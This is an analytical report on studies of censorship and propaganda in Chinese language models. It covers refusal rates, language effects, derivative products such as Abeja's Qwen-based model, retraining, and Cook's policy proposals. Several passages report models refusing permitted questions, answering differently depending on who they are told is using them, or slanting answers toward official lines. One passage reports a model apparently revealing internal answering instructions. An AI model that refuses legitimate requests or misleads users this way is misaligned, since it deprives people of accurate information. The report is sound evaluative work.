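| Llama 2, uncensored version (US) | 2023 | 2.8% | – |
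| GPT-4 (US) | 2023 | about 2% | 10–11% |
| Llama 2 (US) | 2023 | 1.3% | – |
| GPT-4o (US) | 2025 | 0.1% or less | about 8% |
| GPT-3.5 (US) | 2023 | 0% | 6.2% |

The standard error in Pan and Xu's comparisons of each model with GPT-3.5 is about 3.4 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 7 points could be chance. All four Chinese models refused clearly more often than GPT-3.5. Only DeepSeek and Ernie Bot were clearly less accurate, so only two of the four support the paper's general statement that Chinese models are less accurate. BaiChuan may have made few errors because it answered so few questions. Some errors were bizarre; one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

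BaiChuan refused most often about democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues such as Xinjiang and Tibet. Religion came in the middle. Five of the religion questions concerned Falun Gong, but Pan and Xu give no separate figure for them. BaiChuan refused least often about history and about Chinese leaders and policies, and the other Chinese models showed a similar pattern. The apparent conflict with early press tests on Xi may be because Pan and Xu asked only for an introduction to him and used the developers' interface instead of the public apps, which may have extra filters.

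Pan and Xu reason that if training data explained the refusals, models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. Refusals were generally more common in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. They did not test Ernie Bot in English. The gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on the 30 less sensitive questions, which it shouldn't have done if weaker technology or general caution were the cause. ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models from before the Interim Measures, refused least often, though its academic origins may be the reason. Pan and Xu conclude that firms probably restrict their models to comply with the rules, but say that the study does not prove cause.

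The comparison between languages is the weakest step. A Chinese firm may also remove sensitive passages from its English training data, which would narrow the difference. The Chinese questions also use "June Fourth incident" and "three years of difficulty" where the English ones use "massacre" and "Great Chinese Famine", and the blunter wording could itself cause refusals. The refusals are still evidence of company filters, as were the error messages from Baidu's image generator.

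All four Chinese models are now old. Three date from 2023, and the DeepSeek model is from 2025.

### The language of the question

Reporters Without Borders concluded that changing language does not help users get around the censorship, since questions in English, French and Japanese got almost the same answers as those in Mandarin. In 2025, NewsGuard tested five Chinese models on ten false claims that pro-China sources had spread. The models behaved nearly identically in English and Mandarin, and in English they repeated the claims 40 percent of the time. Pan and Xu also found that a model's origin mattered more than the language of the question. But Reporters Without Borders published no counts, and two answers can both follow the official line while one goes much further.

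A larger study, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covered 21,708 trials on nine small models that can read images. Prompts in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of official framing, and the effect appeared in every model, including the two from outside China.

Refusals are less predictable. Ryan and colleagues found that Qwen, when hosted by an American company, refused more often in Chinese, but Willison (2024) quoted a test in which an earlier version, Qwen 2, gave over 80 percent fewer refusals in Chinese than in English. Colville had also found Spark stricter in English on some names, perhaps because iFlytek relied on cruder keyword blocks in that language.

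### Tests from late 2026

Yang and colleagues also compared four generations of Qwen and found that refusals fell while official framing rose. The generations differ in size and design, so the comparison cannot show why. Two AI models graded the answers. In a sample of 200 answers, their grades matched those of most human experts about 89 percent of the time.

Newer and larger models show a similar pattern. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, reported a test by the evaluation company Vals AI that used hundreds of questions in several languages. Recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer and often endorsed official positions instead, though DeepSeek's latest model still refused often. Some answers were frank. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash replied "Yes" and cited United Nations documentation. Models generally gave answers less favourable to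 China when told that a US company was using them, and requiring a yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially. Ozerov's measure also counts any positive description of the Chinese government, so a high score does not necessarily mean the answers were false.

The German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics in September. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17 to 41 percent of the time.

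In October, the company Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. An AI judge classed 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive subjects (87 percent) as censored, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). That is far above any refusal rate in Pan and Xu's study, but the judge probably also counted answers with official framing as censored, in which case the figures are not comparable. Interpretic did not name the judge or say whether anyone had checked its decisions, and the company has an interest in a high figure because it publishes a version of the model with the censorship removed.

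## Cook's 2026 argument that the controls spread abroad

Early in 2026, Cook wrote two articles about Chinese AI outside China. In the first, she maps where people use DeepSeek's chatbot. In the second, she argues that Chinese models carry the CCP's controls into products that other companies build on them, often without users knowing.

### Where people use DeepSeek

A remark on a *Wall Street Journal* podcast that DeepSeek had become the default chatbot on Huawei phones, including outside China, led Cook to check how far it had spread. In *China's DeepSeek*, she used a map of DeepSeek's estimated market share by country from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). The map gives figures for only four countries: 89 percent in China, 56 in Belarus, 49 in Cuba and 43 in Russia. It shades the others in bands, such as 6–10 percent. Cook counted 57 countries at 6 percent or more and found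 that 26 of them are rated Free or Partly Free in Freedom House's index of political freedom. Most of the Free countries she names, including Ghana, Spain and Canada, are in the 6–10 percent band. South Africa is one band higher.

These numbers are less exact than they look. Cook gives 18 percent for Ethiopia and 17 for Zimbabwe without explaining how she got exact figures from a shaded map. The Associated Press's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) put both between 11 and 14 percent. Microsoft estimates adoption from usage data that its software sends back, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. Bright Simons of IMANI, a Ghanaian think-tank, saw no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa, according to *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*. Microsoft also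 sells AI products that compete with DeepSeek. A large market share can also mean few users where overall AI use is low, as in Belarus and Cuba.

The evidence linking DeepSeek's popularity to Huawei phones is a correlation. The Associated Press wrote that DeepSeek was often popular where it was the default on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei. But American chatbots are restricted or hard to get in Russia, Iran and Cuba, and a free chatbot has an obvious appeal in much of Africa. Either could explain DeepSeek's popularity without the phones. Cook qualified the podcast's claim with "if true." She also pointed out that Xiaomi and Oppo, which sell far more phones abroad than Huawei, seem to prefer Google's Gemini for their foreign customers.

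Cook worries that a default chatbot could sway public opinion before elections in countries such as Kenya and Peru. Such influence can't be inferred from market share, because many people use DeepSeek for coding or homework and may never ask it about China. Juan Lavista Ferres, chief data scientist at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, told the Associated Press that DeepSeek was good at mathematics and coding but answered political questions very differently from American models. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) cites an experiment with nearly 77,000 people in which chatbots were effective at shifting political opinions. But that finding concerns chatbots in general, and doesn't establish how DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan would affect a Kenyan voter's views.

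### Answers about Ukraine

Cook's second article appeared on 27 February 2026 on the website of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think-tank. She then published a longer version, *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, in her newsletter. It draws four findings from three European studies. Chinese models repeat official propaganda, sometimes without being asked about China. Their controls affect subjects that matter for other countries' security. The controls carry over into products built on the models. The answers vary with the language, model version and date.

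Cook's main example of unprompted propaganda comes from the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, part of an annual report published on 10 February. The service asked DeepSeek about Estonia, Ukraine and Chinese technology, putting some questions in both English and Chinese, and compared some answers with those of unnamed Western chatbots. About 80 percent of DeepSeek's reply to a question about Russia's attack on Ukraine consisted of China's official positions, although the question had not mentioned China. A reply about the killings in Bucha mentioned civilian casualties and international investigations but also praised China's support for "peace and dialogue". DeepSeek declined to answer when asked directly whether Russia had committed crimes there. One reply about the Donbas region used "we" for the Chinese government, which suggests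 that the model had learned from foreign ministry statements.

The service also reported that DeepSeek's answers became more ideological and evasive as the questions approached the present. DeepSeek was fairly neutral about Estonia's independence in 1991 and the riots in Tallinn in 2007, but it avoided a question about a Chinese ambassador who said in 2023 that former Soviet republics had no effective status in international law. The subject may matter more than the date, because China had little stake in the two older events and a direct stake in the newer examples. The service doesn't say how many questions it asked, how often it repeated them or which version of DeepSeek it used. It may well have picked the worst examples, since it published them as part of a warning about China.

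The audit by Policy Genome, the non-profit that Samokhodskyi founded, is more systematic but very small. It put seven questions about Russian propaganda claims, such as whether Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre, to six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Four were American, and the others were DeepSeek and Alice, which the Russian company Yandex makes. Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 percent of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86 percent of the questions in English. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but 29 percent of its Russian answers endorsed the Kremlin's terms, for example by calling the invasion a "special military operation". Another 14 percent of its Russian answers were misleading, according to *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). Assuming one answer per question, 29 percent is two answers and 14 percent is one, whereas Cook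 writes of "several".

DeepSeek's Russian answers probably have little to do with Chinese censorship. A Chinese rule about Ukraine would presumably apply in every language, and DeepSeek got the facts right in two of the three languages. It probably picked up the phrases from Russian text. The American chatbots never endorsed the propaganda outright, perhaps because their makers had done more to correct them. But in 5 to 19 percent of cases they presented established facts as a matter of opinion.

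Cook combines two different problems when she discusses other security matters. DeepSeek followed the official framing when the Estonian service asked whether Chinese technology was safe, praising China's strict regulations and mentioning no hacking cases. Cook also reports that some Chinese models give out dangerous information, such as how to make weapons, too readily. These failures are serious, but they come from too little control over the models' answers, so they don't support an argument about censorship.

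### Products built on Chinese models

Cook's most important claim concerns derivative models, which developers make by training an existing model further. Users of the new product may not know which model it is built on. Cook cites *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. They tested models from ten companies, including Chinese originals and foreign derivatives, and mostly ran them outside the makers' websites to avoid the extra filters there. They repeated a question three times if the first answer left room for doubt. They looked for "hard propaganda", which repeats official slogans, and "soft propaganda", which reads like an ordinary answer but plays down criticism of China.

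The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with a grant of 100 million yen from Japan's economy ministry. When Colville and colleagues asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it briefly listed the allegations along with the Chinese government's denials. One answer described the model as made by Alibaba Cloud and "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". Its answers about islands that both Japan and China claim depended on the name used in the question. With the Japanese name, Senkaku, the model acknowledged Japan's control of them, but when the question included the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it said they had been Chinese since ancient times.

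NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims, runs on DeepSeek's V3. It gave a balanced answer in English about "the history of Taiwan as its own country", but when the researchers mistakenly typed "it's" for "its", it replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China. In Malay, it refused to recommend any exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture.

Some derivative models also have political limits that didn't come from Beijing. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5 answered factually in English about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen, but called the same information unreliable in Arabic. Indian models built on DeepSeek refused to discuss Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record.

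Cook quotes the study's main finding that none of the ten companies' models was "completely free of Chinese information guidance". A single slanted answer is enough to fail this standard, and the study gives no overall count of slanted answers. GPT-4o and Claude Opus might fail too, since Waight and colleagues found both models' answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

She also misreports the Qwen family as having had more than 9.5 million downloads in October and November 2025 and served as the base for about 2,800 models. In the study, those numbers are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone, so the family's total must be higher. But this model is also one of the milder ones. It discussed the Tiananmen massacre in several languages, and at first it seemed to Colville and colleagues almost free of controls, though it followed the party line on religion and on human rights in Tibet.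 The newer Qwen3 model they tested, which had 1.29 million downloads in the same two months, was much stricter, especially in English.

### Whether retraining removes the bias

Critics could reply that the bias is easy to fix because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. Some evidence supports this. The Qwen3 models that Casademunt and colleagues studied sometimes gave correct answers on censored subjects, so the models contained the knowledge. Colville and colleagues found almost no official guidance in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model trained without the usual round of example answers, but some of the highest levels in a later R1 model. This suggests that much of the bias enters late in training, where a developer has a better chance of undoing it. Waight and colleagues needed only a small set of articles to tilt Llama 2 towards Beijing, and a similar amount of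 other text might tilt a model back.

None of the retraining attempts that Colville and colleagues examined has removed the guidance entirely. Developers released versions of DeepSeek that no longer refused sensitive questions but still gave slanted answers. Colville and colleagues also point to cases in which a retrained model became censored again after developers compressed it to run on smaller computers.

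Abeja's model is not strong enough evidence on this point to support Cook's argument. The company wanted small, accurate models that work offline in Japanese factories and offices, and nothing in the study suggests that it tried hard to change what the model had learned about Xinjiang. Its model shows what happens when a developer has other priorities. Most developers probably do, since thorough retraining costs money and requires knowledge of Chinese politics that few of them have.

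### The claim of deliberate policy

Cook writes that the patterns in the three studies "reflect deliberate PRC policy choices". She is right about the controls themselves, since Chinese rules require them. The government also wants Chinese AI to spread. Its 2021 five-year plan encouraged developers to share their code, and a centre run by the Guangxi provincial government trains models in South-East Asian languages and connects Chinese companies with customers there.

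It is much harder to show that Beijing designed these models to persuade foreigners. Cook quotes an ambition to "command greater discourse power on the international stage", which she attributes to Chinese scholars and officials. The words come from a 2018 article by the AI scientist Gao Wen, published more than four years before ChatGPT, and he was describing whoever opened up new areas of AI. *Guided Intelligence* has a better example, from December 2024, when a journalism professor in Shanghai argued in a journal under the CCP's Propaganda Department that generative AI could give foreign audiences an alternative to "Western-centrism". But this is one academic's proposal, and it doesn't show that any company was ordered to carry it out.

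Cook also relies on instructions that models appeared to reveal. Qwen3 produced a list of five principles for answering a question about China's reputation, including keeping the answer positive and avoiding criticism. A model generates such a list as it generates any other text, so it may be a plausible guess rather than a copy of anything Alibaba wrote. The fifth principle, to make sure the answer is in English, makes little sense as a permanent company rule. The one-sided answers are better evidence of how Alibaba trained the model, though they don't show its reasons.

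Policy Genome's audit cannot support a claim about intent. Samokhodskyi writes in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* that its purpose is to measure accuracy and bias, "not to prove intent or infer causality".

### Why the controls remain abroad

Because the Interim Measures exempt services offered only abroad, a Chinese firm could legally build an uncensored model for foreigners. Most don't, probably because a firm that serves both markets must make its model comply for China anyway, and a separate foreign version would cost more to train and test. When such a firm publishes its model's files, developers abroad download the version approved in China. According to Colville and colleagues, most of the models that Chinese authorities promote through international partnerships are also registered models or adaptations of them.

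Firms also have a political reason for caution. State bodies have invested in iFlytek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, and an executive in Beijing has little to gain from a chatbot that criticises Xi Jinping abroad. When Reporters Without Borders set the location of its test accounts to New York, the three Chinese chatbots still followed the official line, although the questions were in Chinese.

Moonshot's Kimi is a partial exception. The downloadable version of Kimi-K2-Thinking repeated the government's account of Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. On the company's international website, where the model could search the web, it gave balanced answers about religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy and drew on sources such as Human Rights Watch. Other answers, including some on Xinjiang, began with international sources but ended in a refusal. Colville and colleagues think web access explains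 most of the difference. If so, a foreign developer who installs Kimi without a search tool gets more biased answers than visitors to Moonshot's website do.

Even the website had a subtler slant. The researchers asked it six times for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and each time its first recommendation was a study tour run by two Chinese universities. Cook cites this as an example of steering users towards official sources. But each answer also included an international programme, and the study found no definite connection between one of the universities, Hong Kong Baptist University, and the Xinjiang government.

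### What Cook wants done

ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argued in March that censorship had not driven customers away, since companies such as DeepSeek had built models that could compete worldwide. If it had, the market might have solved the problem without new rules. In a survey of 292 European AI users cited in *Guided Intelligence*, 87 percent said they would be willing to use a Chinese model. But an East Asia Forum article summarised by IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026) described widespread distrust among governments and users. Another copy of the story, *Chinese AI Models Distrusted Over Censorship* (2026), reported that DeepSeek's downloads fell from 171 million to 35 million, but did not make clear over what period. Both accounts may be right, because people can stop using DeepSeek's app while developers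 keep building products with Chinese models. Those products worry Cook most, since their users have no obvious reason to be suspicious.

Among other remedies, Cook proposes that regulators require developers to disclose which model underlies any new application. Colville and colleagues want the EU to add this requirement to its AI Act, and they argue that it would add no cost. A label would help a school or ministry decide what to test before buying, although users couldn't tell from it which answers to distrust.

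Cook also wants public authorities to pay for independent audits of high-impact systems, ideally every year and regardless of the model's origin. Evidence from American models supports auditing more than Chinese ones. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, reported a July study by Meta's Oversight Board in which Anthropic's Claude agreed to write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one criticising China's leader, Thailand's king or Saudi Arabia's crown prince.

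For developers, she supports a proposal from *Guided Intelligence* to publicly fund thoroughly retrained versions of Chinese models for anyone to use. The EU already offers developers free computing power that could serve this purpose, but its AI Act discourages such retraining. According to Colville and colleagues, a company that offers someone else's model to the public has lighter duties than its builder, but takes on the builder's duties if it retrains the model substantially. A firm can therefore save money and paperwork by leaving the bias in place.

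She also wants schools and public media-literacy programmes to teach the basic facts about Chinese information controls. Some of this information now reaches the public through the press. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* covered Qwen's silence on Tiananmen and its intolerance of Winnie the Pooh, a character often used to mock Xi.

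Cook also asks policymakers to promote open-weight models from outside China. Of the 13 most capable open-weight models listed in *Guided Intelligence*, seven were Chinese, and the other six included models from OpenAI and Meta. Developers who wanted the most capable one still had a reason to choose a Chinese model, because the research firm Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi-K2 first at the time.
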